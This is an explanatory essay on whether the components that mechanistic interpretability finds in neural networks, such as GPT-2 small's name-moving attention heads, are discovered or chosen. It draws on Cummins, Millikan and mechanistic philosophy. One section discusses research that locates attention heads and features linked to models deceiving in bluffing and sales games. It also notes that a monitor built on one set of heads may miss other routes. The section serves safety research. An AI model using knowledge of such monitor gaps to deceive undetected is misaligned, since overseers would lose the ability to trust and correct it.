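# Are the Components Identified in Neural Networks Discovered or Chosen?

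## What are the parts of a neural network, and how are they given roles?

An artificial neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them in many steps using millions or billions of adjustable values called weights, and outputs another list. In a language model, the input represents text split into words and word fragments called tokens, and the output is a score for every token that could come next. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them little by little until the scores fit a huge body of text. The trained model can do things such as complete a sentence with the right name, but training doesn't produce an explanation of how it does them.

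Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what the parts of a network do after it has been trained. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers usually split the network into parts, propose a description of each part's functional role, and then validate the descriptions. The result resembles a parts list for a machine that nobody designed. One component copies names, another marks repeated words, and some researchers now report components for deception. The question is whether such a list reflects only what training put into the network, or also the decisions researchers made while compiling it.

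### The parts

Nearly all of this research concerns the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For each token a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, which it passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the list. It computes something from the list and adds the result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this for layer $\ell$ as

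$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list that arrives, the other two terms are what the layer's two blocks add, and $h'_\ell$ is the list after the first block's addition. Since every layer works this way, the list at any depth equals the encoded input plus everything the blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and because it is a sum, they can ask what each block added.

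The first block consists of attention heads that run in parallel. A head moves information between positions in the text. It gives each token up to the current one a share of "attention", then adds a mixture of information from the tokens with large shares to the running sum. The second block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. A neuron is one entry in one of these lists of numbers, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input.

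Heads and neurons are built into the network, in the sense that its code computes them separately. A direction is a weighted sum of neuron activations that the code does not compute separately. An invented example with two neurons and four kinds of sentence shows why a direction can be useful.

| Sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Half their sum | Half their difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense statement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
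| Present-tense question | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Past-tense question | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Present-tense statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has the same value for a past-tense statement and a present-tense question, so it doesn't track tense or whether the sentence is a question. Neuron 2 doesn't track either property. But together the two neurons encode both, along directions that don't line up with either neuron. Half their sum is 2 exactly when the sentence is in the past tense, and half their difference is 2 exactly when it is a question.

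The weights in those last two columns (½ and ½, ½ and −½) do not appear anywhere in the network. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that the analyst has to supply them, usually by training a second model such as a sparse autoencoder, and there are infinitely many directions to choose from. The network does constrain the choice in some places. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the computation treats individual neurons differently from directions that combine several neurons. But Barez and colleagues note that no operation in the residual stream singles out the neurons.

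Researchers hope to find features and circuits. A feature is a structure in the network's activity, often a direction, that stands for some property of the text. By the survey's definition, its activity must both predict the property and affect the output. A circuit is a subset of components, with the connections among them, that together carry out a task. To look for either, the analyst must choose a kind of part to study before the first experiment. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that even methods with no labelled data assume something about which parts to study, and that a wrong assumption will make the analysis fail. For example, an analyst who studied the network in the table one neuron at a time would miss both tense and questions.

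### From a changed output to a role

In the best-known worked case, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct word, "Mary". They measured success as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

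Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest method sets a head's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output as a roughly constant input. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences share (that a name is coming) and removes what varies (which name). If the gap between "Mary" and "John" then shrinks, the head was helping to produce it.

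Activation patching is more delicate, because it swaps in activity from another specific sentence. It goes like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save the activity of every head.
2. Run it on a counterpart in which Mary, not John, gives the drink. The right answer is now "John".
3. Run the counterpart again, but overwrite one head's activity with the value saved in step 1, and let everything downstream recompute.
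4. Measure how far the output has moved back towards "Mary", then repeat for the next head.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) expresses the change in score difference after patching as a fraction of the gap between the original and the counterpart. If the score difference is 3.5 on the original, −3.5 on the counterpart and 0 after patching (numbers made up for illustration), patching the head restored half of the gap.

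An experimenter can also patch the other way, from the counterpart into the original, and see whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Restoring the behaviour shows that the patched activity was sufficient for it, and breaking the behaviour shows that the activity was necessary. Suppose a third component works only if heads A and B both do. Restoring A alone then won't restore the behaviour, but breaking A alone will break it. If the component needs only one of the two heads, restoring A alone is enough, and breaking A alone has no effect.

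If patching part of a network changes the output, that establishes that the part has a causal effect on the output. According to interventionism, a view in the philosophy of science, X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y with everything else held fixed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) applies this idea to neural networks and contrasts it with merely decoding information from them. If someone threw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might read the word off the ripples, even though the word has no function in the pond. Patching rules out the similar case in which information can be decoded from a network but plays no role in producing its output.

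A positive result from activation patching shows that a component deals with the difference between two inputs, which the experimenter chose. It does not yet give the component a role. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activity from "The Louvre is in" identifies parts that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt identifies parts that handle the language.

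Wang and colleagues needed more evidence to show that a head moves names than to show that it matters. Three heads had a large positive effect on the final scores. They gave most of their attention to the correct name (0.59 on average), which suggested that they copied whatever they attended to. When the researchers simulated each head attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five predictions in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads Name Mover Heads and gave them the last step in a simple procedure: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the one that remains.

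Then they ablated all three heads at once, and the score difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, several of which had been doing something else, now supplied the name. This result is consistent with the claim that the three heads move names, but it shows that the model doesn't need them to name Mary.

### Three meanings of "chosen"

The claim that researchers choose the components they report could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

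The claim may be that a component has a role only relative to an analysis of the model. The label "Name Mover" assumes an account in which the model finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the rest, with this head doing the outputting. Without that account, there is only a head that makes a measurable difference to some scores. The philosopher Robert Cummins held that functions in general work this way. Roles can be relative to an analysis without being arbitrary, just as whether a town is upstream depends on a reference point, but once someone has chosen that point, the river's course determines the answer. Similarly, the copying test could have produced evidence against the role Wang and colleagues gave the head.

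Their circuit also contains induction heads, which earlier researchers had described as continuing a repeated pattern. In this circuit, the output of those heads marks the position of the first "John". Barez and colleagues add that labels such as "previous-token copier" reflect possibly subjective choices, including how much detail to use when describing a part. Automated labeling still involves choices made by people. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), AI agents test a hypothesis about each component and then use the results to help assign it a role from a list that someone wrote beforehand.

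A different complaint is method-dependence, which means that the findings change with the method even though the network and task stay the same. Zhang and Nanda repeated the Mary-and-John search with two ways of corrupting the input, swapping a name or adding random noise. Using the probability of the right answer as their measure, they detected one of the three Name Movers by swapping names and none by adding noise. On factual questions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16 that nearly disappeared with swapping. There could still be a correct answer if noise is simply the worse method. It made one head that helps with the task look harmful, and Zhang and Nanda suspect that it pushes the network into states it never normally enters. Other instability is harder to blame on a bad method. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), the circuit found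 can change substantially when the example inputs are replaced with equivalent ones or the prompts are paraphrased.

Even when analysts agree on the analysis and the method, several incompatible accounts may pass every test. This is called underdetermination. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports four kinds of cases: different circuits that reproduce a network's behaviour without error, different interpretations of one circuit, different algorithms that match the network's computation perfectly, and different places in the network where one algorithm fits equally well. Underdetermination is more serious than analysis-relativity, where two analysts can both be right because they ask different questions. Here they ask the same question and get conflicting answers, and no test they have run shows which is right.

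Further work resolves some of these conflicts, though it may not resolve all of them. Barez and colleagues describe how one team explained the algorithm inside networks trained on group operations (a generalisation of arithmetic), a second team called that explanation incomplete and proposed a rival, and a third found a broader explanation that included both.

### What it means to find the part responsible for deception

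Safety researchers want to find the components that produce deception in a model so that they can monitor or disable them. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, tested four models in five situations where misleading the other party is advantageous, including a bluffing card game and a used-car sale. In each model, they identified a small set of attention heads, between 0.8% and 8.3% of the total. Patching these heads with activity from an honest continuation made the sentence in which the model commits to deceiving 45.5% to 75.4% less likely in the card game and 30.7% to 77.3% less likely in the other situations. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, list 112 "deception features" in Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

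If a part's role depends on the analysis, these are parts for two different capacities. Merrill and Srivastava count an act as deceptive when it departs from a standard fixed by the true state of the environment. In their maze game, any advice off the shortest route counts as deceptive, and they acknowledge that this makes poor navigation look the same as deceit. Lim and colleagues told the model to keep a word secret and counted it as deceptive if it did. By that standard, an assistant that guards a password as instructed is deceiving. The heads picked in the card game also worked in the car sale, which is good evidence that they contribute something common to both. Whether "deception" is the right name for that contribution depends on the labels.

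The more a part depends on the method used to find it, the less firmly we should draw its boundary. Merrill and Srivastava ranked the heads and kept the smallest set that halved the probability of the deceptive sentence in the card game. A stricter cut-off would have given a larger set. Lim and colleagues tried only one strength of intervention and one ready-made set of features. Their results also don't fit the label well. Turning down the ten most frequent features made every deceptive answer non-deceptive, but turning them up did the same to half of the deceptive answers.

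Underdetermination is the most troublesome for safety because it concerns what else might be in the model. If a second set of heads would pass the same tests, a monitor trained on the first set may cover only one of several routes, and disabling that route may have as little effect as removing the Name Movers did. A negative finding is even weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues advise researchers who find nothing to state where they looked, for instance among the components with the top tenth of attribution scores, rather than announce that no deception circuit exists.

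## What does a causal-role analysis make a component's function depend on?

Before the mid-1970s, philosophers usually assumed that a part's function explains why the part exists. On this view, vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate blood. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, thought this was the wrong thing to explain. A sundial has a pointer because pointers cast shadows, but only because somebody wanted a shadow and put the pointer there, and nobody put hearts into vertebrates. Since an artificial pump can circulate blood too, the need for circulation can't explain why an animal has a heart instead of some other pump. The heart's pumping does explain the circulation.

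For Cummins, a component's function is part of an explanation of what the whole system can do. Interpretability researchers also usually start with something a model can do, such as completing a sentence correctly, and try to explain how the model does it. Identifying a component's function in this sense does not settle why training produced the component.

### Two ways to explain a disposition

To say that something has a function is partly to say that it has a disposition. If a head's function is to copy names, there must be circumstances in which it would copy one. Cummins treats a disposition as a lawlike regularity that holds only for certain things. For example, sugar dissolves in water but sand doesn't, so something about sugar must explain the difference.

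We can explain a disposition by bringing it under a general law. For example, some objects rise when released underwater. By Archimedes' principle, water pushes a submerged object upwards with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces. These objects weigh less than that water, so the upward force exceeds their weight and they rise. The same law covers objects that sink. This explanation doesn't divide the object into parts or refer to functions.

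The other way is to analyse the disposition into several simpler ones, which may belong to the object or to its parts. Exercising the simpler ones in an organised way must amount to exercising the original. Cummins calls this organisation a program, meaning only that someone could draw it as a flow chart. In his example, an assembly line can make a product because each station can do one task, and doing the tasks in the right order yields the product. A worker can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is whichever of them the explanation of the line's capacity appeals to. If the line makes two products, a skill irrelevant to making the first may be the worker's function in making the second. Some philosophers of neuroscience similarly hold that one brain area has different functions in different contexts.

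Ideally, analysis continues until the remaining capacities are simple enough for general laws to explain. In an organism, that means going down to physiology. In a neural network, analysis reaches that point sooner, because the smallest steps are multiplications and additions, which don't need to be broken down further.

### What the definition leaves to the analyst

Cummins puts the two ideas together in a definition. Relative to an analysis A of a system s's capacity to ψ, the function of a part x is to φ if and only if:

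1. x is able to φ in s, and
2. A gives an appropriate and adequate explanation of how s is able to ψ, and x's ability to φ is part of that explanation.

The second column illustrates the letters with Cummins's examples, and the third uses the attention heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

| | Heart | Name Mover Head |
|---|---|---|
| System (s) | Circulatory system | GPT-2 small |
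| Capacity to explain (ψ) | Transporting food, oxygen and wastes | Continuing the sentence with "Mary" |
| Part (x) | The heart | One attention head |
| Capacity of the part (φ) | Pumping | Copying the name it attends to |
| Analysis (A) | The heart pumps blood, which carries the materials | Find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other |

The analyst chooses which capacity ψ to explain. A circulatory system also gives off heat and makes noise, and nothing in the blood vessels makes transport the capacity to explain. The choice affects which parts belong to the system as well as what their functions are. Cummins mentions glial cells, which are certainly in the brain. It is less clear whether they belong to the nervous system or are merely auxiliary to it, because a part belongs to that system only if its capacities help to explain how the animal responds to stimuli, coordinates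 movement and so on. Likewise, whether an attention head belongs to the name-completing circuit depends on the analysis, even though its location in the network does not.

Whether the part can φ is a matter of fact. When Wang and colleagues simulated the heads they studied attending fully to a name, that name nearly always came out among the top predictions, though it might not have. But the ability alone doesn't give a part its function, since something may be able to pump and never work as a pump, so the definition needs its second condition.

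Whether the analysis explains the capacity is also a matter of fact. The steps must be enough to produce the capacity, and the system must actually take them. An experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, described in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025), shows the difference between these conditions. Participants saw a list of numbers, waited, saw a test number, and pulled one of two levers to indicate whether it had been on the list. They could have reached the right answer either by checking the list in memory and stopping at the first match, or by checking the whole list every time. With a list of $n$ numbers, someone who stops at a match needs $(n+1)/2$ checks on average when the number is there and $n$ when it isn't. For five numbers, that means three checks rather than five, so they should answer "yes" faster than "no". Sternberg found equal response times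 and concluded that people check the whole list.

The answers alone give no way to choose between the two analyses. If "adequate" meant only that the steps would suffice to produce the answers, both analyses would be adequate, and a participant's memory would have two incompatible functions. It makes more sense to require that the system actually take the steps, and Sternberg's timings are evidence about whether it does.

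"Appropriate" is harder to pin down. Cummins uses the word to exclude pointless analyses, and much of the later dispute concerns whether he can.

### Two kidneys

The definition doesn't require the part to be necessary. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had proposed that it should. On his account, saying that chlorophyll's function is to enable photosynthesis means that plants can't photosynthesise without it. Cummins gave his own left kidney as a counterexample. Its function is to remove waste from his blood, but his blood would still be clean without it because his right kidney works too.

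Nagel's defenders could reply that only the pair of kidneys has the function. But Cummins asks us to suppose that scientists had at first known only about the left kidney. If the reply were right, everything they said about its function would have been false because of a second kidney they hadn't found yet. That seems wrong, because the left kidney's filtering is part of how the blood gets clean, whatever the right kidney would do without it.

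Ablation tests whether a component is necessary, so a weak result doesn't show that the component lacks a function. Ablating the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small had little effect because the model has backup heads that compensate for the loss. To learn what the Name Mover Heads had been doing, a researcher would have to measure their contribution in the intact model or ablate the backup heads too.

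A large effect from ablation can also mislead. Removing a computer's power supply stops it from adding, but the power supply doesn't do the adding. To identify the power supply's function correctly, someone has to say what it contributes and how the other parts use that contribution.

### Are functions too cheap?

If a function needs only a capacity and an analysis, almost any effect might seem to count as a function. Cummins raised this problem himself, with a deliberately trivial analysis. Each part of a mammal's circulatory system makes its own sound, and the sounds combine into an overall "circulatory noise". The heartbeat makes the noise throb, and because the heart can beat at different rates, the noise can have different tempos. All of this is true, which raises the question of whether making a throbbing noise is therefore the heart's function.

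Cummins answers that the value of an analysis increases with three things: how much less sophisticated the parts' capacities are than the capacity they explain, how much they differ from it in type, and how complex the program that combines them is. The third tends to rise with the other two, because it takes a lot of organisation to get from storing ones and zeros to solving logic problems. An analysis of circulatory noise has little value by any of these measures, because it explains a noise by smaller noises that add up. Cummins admits that there is no sharp line, and that talk of functions makes less and less sense as organisation matters less.

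Transformers make it easy to produce an analysis like the one of circulatory noise. Since each block adds its output to a running sum, a researcher can hold one final rescaling step fixed and split the score difference between "Mary" and "John" into contributions:

$$\Delta = c_0 + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

Here $c_0$ comes from the encoded input and every other term comes from one head or MLP. The sum is exact and a good guide to where to look. But if we say that a head's function is to favour "Mary", we have explained a preference for "Mary" by smaller preferences for "Mary". Wang and colleagues' account does better, because marking a repeated word is a different kind of job from naming Mary. A "deception feature" has the same weakness as the list of contributions if all we know about it is that turning it up or down changes how often the model deceives.

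These criteria measure how interesting an analysis is, not whether it is true, so an elaborate flow chart does well on them even if the system never follows it. They also don't entirely rule out the claim that the heart's function is to make a throbbing sound, which Cummins accepts may be true relative to some analysis. If psychologists explained some mental disposition partly by the regular thump of the heartbeat, it wouldn't even sound odd to call the heart a noise-maker.

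Ruth Millikan's counterexample in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), the water cycle, is harder to dismiss as uninteresting. Clouds make rain, which fills streams and rivers and keeps the soil moist enough for plants to grow. The parts do different things in an organised sequence, so the analysis does reasonably well on Cummins's measures, and it gives clouds a function. Millikan doesn't call this false, but she distinguishes what a thing functions as from the function it has, in the sense of a purpose. A cloud functions as a rain producer, just as a rock can function as a paperweight, but the cloud has no purpose.

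Cummins had set purposes aside, so the objection succeeds only against someone who expects his definition to supply them. The label "Name Mover" describes what a head does in a process, so it can apply whether or not the head has a purpose. Calling a head defective, or saying what it is supposed to do, requires more than a description of what it does.

### Functions from a history of selection

Philosophers who want functions to involve purposes often appeal to a part's history. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a part's function is the effect because of which the part is there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with redirecting the whole debate and regards much of the later work as refining its idea. Cummins objected that if there is a sense of "because" in which the heart is there because it pumps and not because it makes sounds, that sense needs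 explaining as much as "function" does.

Millikan explains function by history, although she denies that her account overlaps with Wright's, whose "because" doesn't refer to past causes. In her account, an item has the "proper function" F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and exists partly because they did. It also has that function if it comes from a device that has the function F and normally gets F done by producing such items. Our ancestors' hearts pumped and also made sounds, but only the pumping helped to spread the genes for hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's proper function, whatever capacity a scientist wants to explain.

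If a part's function depends on its history, the part can also have a function it fails to perform. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that won't open any can is still a can opener. Cummins's first condition seems to exclude both, because it requires the part to be able to do its job. His defenders can reply that abilities depend on conditions, so a failing heart that would pump well with medication is able to pump when medication is included in the conditions. The reply can even cover a heart that nobody can repair, because the conditions don't have to be achievable in practice.

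Training gives a network a history that may be of the right sort. At each step, the training procedure measures the model's error $L$ on a sample of text and adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and $\eta$ sets the step size. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts these updates as cumulative selection on the weights. One objection is that mutations are random, while the gradient steers the changes to the weights. The reply is that selective breeding also controls the variation among offspring and still meets the standard conditions for selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead locates the variation in a network's random initial weights and describes training as strong, highly directed selection.

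The way neural networks are trained weakens one of Cummins's arguments against basing a component's function on its history. He held that natural selection doesn't explain why an organism has a part, because selection removes bad genetic plans but never changes an organism's own plan. He pointed to the contractile vacuole, which expels excess water from freshwater protozoans. Marine protozoans have one too, although they have no excess water to expel, and the vacuole is almost certainly there for the same reason in both. Training, however, changes a network's weights because of the errors they produced. We can therefore say that an attention head is the way it is because of what its earlier versions did, in a more literal sense than Cummins would allow for a heart.

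Even so, researchers probably can't derive the functions they report from the history of training. The gradient reflects a weight's total effect on the error across everything in the sample. Training therefore selected a head for whatever it did to reduce error on a huge variety of text, of which sentences about two people and a gift are a tiny part. To find out whether training selected the head for copying names, a researcher would first have to decide how to divide the text into kinds and then separate the gradients that came from each, so the answer would still depend on the researcher's choice.

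A useful capacity might also be a by-product of changes that reduced error somewhere else. It would then have no proper function, however much the model depended on it. By contrast, Cummins argues that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, we would still say their wings have the function of enabling them to fly, because flight would still need explaining.

Millikan accepts that if molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of you, the thing that looks like its heart would not have the function of pumping blood, because it would have the wrong history. Now suppose that a random-number generator happened to produce the weights of GPT-2 small. Every patching experiment would give the same results on both networks, but on her account only the trained one could have parts with proper functions. So experiments on a finished network can at best be evidence about its history.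 Millikan thinks such evidence is very good in practice, since nothing with such intricate dispositions has ever arisen without the right history. That may settle whether a network's parts have proper functions at all, but not which of a head's many effects is its function.

### Functional analyses as unfinished mechanisms

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver proposed a different limit in 2011. They think that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, meaning incomplete mechanistic explanations. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post introducing their paper, Piccinini explains that a functional analysis leaves out some of the structure and becomes a full mechanistic explanation once someone fills it in. In a passage that *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* quotes at length, Piccinini and Craver conclude that psychological explanations are mechanistic,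 because psychologists explain capacities by functional analysis.

This limits the analyst because Piccinini and Craver count a smaller capacity as a real part of the explanation only if specific components, or specific configurations of them, have it. By this standard, "find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other" starts to explain how GPT-2 small works only once Wang and colleagues say which heads carry out each step. If nothing in the network discarded the repeated name, the analysis would be wrong even if it predicted every output.

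Several philosophers reply that an analysis can explain without mentioning any parts. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation*, argues that some models of how people recognise and categorise objects aren't mechanistic and still meet the standards for good explanations. Rumana describes a similar argument by Lawrence Shapiro about Sternberg's experiment. People answer no faster when the number was on the list, because they check the whole list either way. Adding where in the brain the checking happens wouldn't improve that explanation, and could make it less general, since different brains (or different language models) might carry out the same steps with different parts.

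Rumana concedes these cases and defends the argument only for complete explanations of a single piece of behaviour. Such an explanation has to include everything that made a difference to the behaviour, and the parts did. This narrower claim is still useful to safety researchers. To disable a behaviour in a particular model, they need to know which parts of that model produce it, and a flow chart that fits many models doesn't show this.

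Another weakness of the argument, according to *The Distinctness Question*, is that Piccinini and Craver's central premise describes what functional analyses are, but they support it with claims about how psychologists ought to back up their theories. In *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Barberis distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are the same in kind, that the first is a form of the second, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory sketches. Barberis argues that both are sub-kinds of explanation by idealised scientific models, so they could be related without either being a form of the other. Interpretability researchers could still adopt the demand for parts as a standard without believing that psychologists already follow it.

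That standard may rule out less than it seems to. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that even the best-developed accounts of mechanism don't settle which parts are the proper ones, or at which level to describe a system. This is a practical problem in a neural network, where heads, neurons and directions are all candidates and experimenters can intervene on any of them. If an analyst may also define new components wherever the analysis needs them, the demand that every step belong to a component excludes very little. Craver himself came to hold that identifying a mechanism depends partly on the investigator's perspective.

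Rumana suggests that a description of the mechanism might also leave out the task. In Sternberg's experiment, pulling a particular lever was correct because the instructions linked it to "yes", not because of anything in the participant's brain. If tasks are independent of the mechanisms that perform them, an explanation of how people get the answer right has to mention both. Rumana doesn't claim to have proved this independence, and philosophers who define a task by what a mechanism does, or by what evolution selected it to do, will disagree. But the Mary-and-John case looks similar. "Mary" is the right continuation because of what the sentence means to English readers, which a complete list of GPT-2's weights wouldn't include.

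### Relative, but to what?

A component's function depends on the chosen capacity and analysis, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30, the passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Neither is the real velocity, but "5 metres per second relative to the track" would be false. Similarly, a claim about a component's function can be true or false only once the capacity and analysis are specified. Some facts don't depend on the analysis at all. For example, replacing an attention head's output with its average changes the score by the same amount whatever the experimenter thinks the head is for.

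Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one of the passenger's velocities into the other by adding or subtracting 30, but no such rule converts a head's role in completing names into its role in another capacity. Somebody has to analyse that other capacity. The passenger also has exactly one velocity relative to the track, whereas Cummins's definition doesn't guarantee that a capacity has only one adequate analysis. If two analyses of the same capacity give a head incompatible roles, at least one of them is wrong, and if both have passed every test of adequacy, the tests were too weak to rule out the wrong one.

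## How does the description of the task decide which components count?

A component's role depends on which capacity the analysis explains. To run an experiment on a capacity such as "naming the person who gets the drink", researchers have to turn that phrase into input sentences for the model and numbers to compare. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe a task as a human concept that circuit researchers never define formally and instead represent with a dataset. The dataset is one of four choices that determine which capacity a circuit explains.

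| Choice | In the Mary-and-John study | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 15 sentence templates with two names, one of them repeated | Sentences about three people might need other heads |
| Contrasting inputs | The same templates with three unrelated names | Swapping the two people's roles keeps the fact that a name is repeated |
| Replacement for a removed part | Its average over the contrasting sentences | Zero also removes the information that a name is coming |
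| Score | Score for "Mary" minus score for "John" | The probability of "Mary" also rewards parts that favour names in general |

Researchers can make these choices in many different ways. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) divided the method of removing parts into six smaller choices and compared seven published studies. No two studies had made all six choices the same way.

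Patching traces only the difference between two inputs, so the choice of contrast affects which components it finds. Suppose the original prompt is "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If the contrast is "Mary and John … Mary gave a drink to", the answer changes from the first name to the second, so both the name and its position change. If the contrast is "John and Mary … Mary gave a drink to", the answer becomes "John" but is still the first name, so only the name changes. Heimersheim and Nanda list both contrasts and note that they trace different properties.

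Some of the heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small would show up under only one of these contrasts. They pass on the position of the repeated name's first appearance, which four later heads use to steer the model away from the name. Patching the early heads from sentences in which that position differed caused at least 88% of the drop in score difference that patching the four later heads caused. When the sentences had a different name in the same position, the figure was under 8%. A researcher who used only the second kind of contrast would have had good reason to leave the early heads out of the circuit.

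Miller and colleagues show the effect of the replacement in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Overwriting that connection with its activity on another input therefore changes nothing, so by this test the connection is not in the circuit. But if it is set to zero, the model loses the positions and fails, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) had included such connections in the correct circuit, but tested three search algorithms that replaced activity with values from other inputs, so the algorithms seemed to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by the same kind of replacement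 that the algorithms used, all three recovered it perfectly.

The choice of metric can also make a component look more or less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a word's logit, the model's raw score for that word, might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy doesn't change until the top answer does. They trust the difference between two words' logits most, though a patch that damages the model may increase that difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit.

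### When both parts are needed, and when either will do

Corrupting one part and restoring one part can lead to opposite conclusions about the same parts. Suppose parts A and B both feed into part C, which produces the behaviour. In the table, 1 means the behaviour appears.

| A | B | C needs both (A AND B) | C needs either (A OR B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Original | 0 | 1 |
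| Original | Corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 |

Corrupting one part moves us from the first row to the second or third, which changes only the AND column. Restoring one part moves us from the last row to the second or third, which changes only the OR column. Patching C itself has an effect in all four cases.

The order in which an automated search tests components can also determine which ones count. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that restores components one at a time and leaves a component restored if nothing happens. When the behaviour needs both A and B (an AND), restoring A first does nothing, so the search discards A as irrelevant. Restoring B with A still restored then brings the behaviour back, so the search reports B alone. If it had started with B, it would have reported A alone, even though both are equally necessary.

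Heimersheim and Nanda expect both patterns in real transformers. A later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND, and heads that can stand in for each other behave like an OR. An experimenter can find an OR by corrupting two parts together, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss three interchangeable heads. Real parts are also rarely all-or-nothing. Backup heads often make up for only some of what an ablated head did (about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite), so ablating that head still has an effect.

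### The Mary-and-John circuit, and what happened when people changed the test

The circuit that Wang and colleagues reported contains 26 attention heads, in seven classes.

| Class | What the heads do in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | At the second "John", signal that the name has appeared before, and where |
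| Induction Heads | Send the same signal, using what the Previous Token Heads copied |
| S-Inhibition Heads | Stop the Name Mover Heads from attending to "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | Copy "Mary" to the output if the Name Mover Heads are gone |

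GPT-2 small kept 87% of its usual score difference between the names when everything outside the circuit was ablated. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full model. But faithfulness didn't determine which heads belonged to the circuit. A simpler circuit without the last two classes of heads matched the full model at least as well, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. Wang and colleagues kept the extra heads because they also wanted the circuit to keep matching the model when more heads were removed from both.

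Backup heads count as components because of that requirement. Before the ablation, the eight backup heads did various things. Four behaved much like Name Movers, two copied both names equally, one copied the first "John", and one seemed to track the subject of each clause. Some of these heads have little to do with naming Mary in an undamaged model, but they are essential if the capacity to be explained is still naming Mary after damage. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of the test, which searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model behave differently. Some sets made the two differ by up to 87% of the original score difference.

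Miller and colleagues then measured the same circuit's faithfulness in other reasonable ways:

- Removing connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially.
- Replacing activity with values from one other sentence, rather than an average, lowered it.
- Removing heads at every word, instead of only where the circuit didn't use them, lowered it too.
- The order of the two names in the prompt changed it, as did the number of sentences in the average.

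Some combinations gave more than 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Others gave less than 0%, meaning that it favoured "John". The order of the arithmetic also mattered. In an invented example, the full model favours the right name by 4 in one sentence and by 1 in another, while the circuit favours it by 3 and by 2. Averaging across the sentences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

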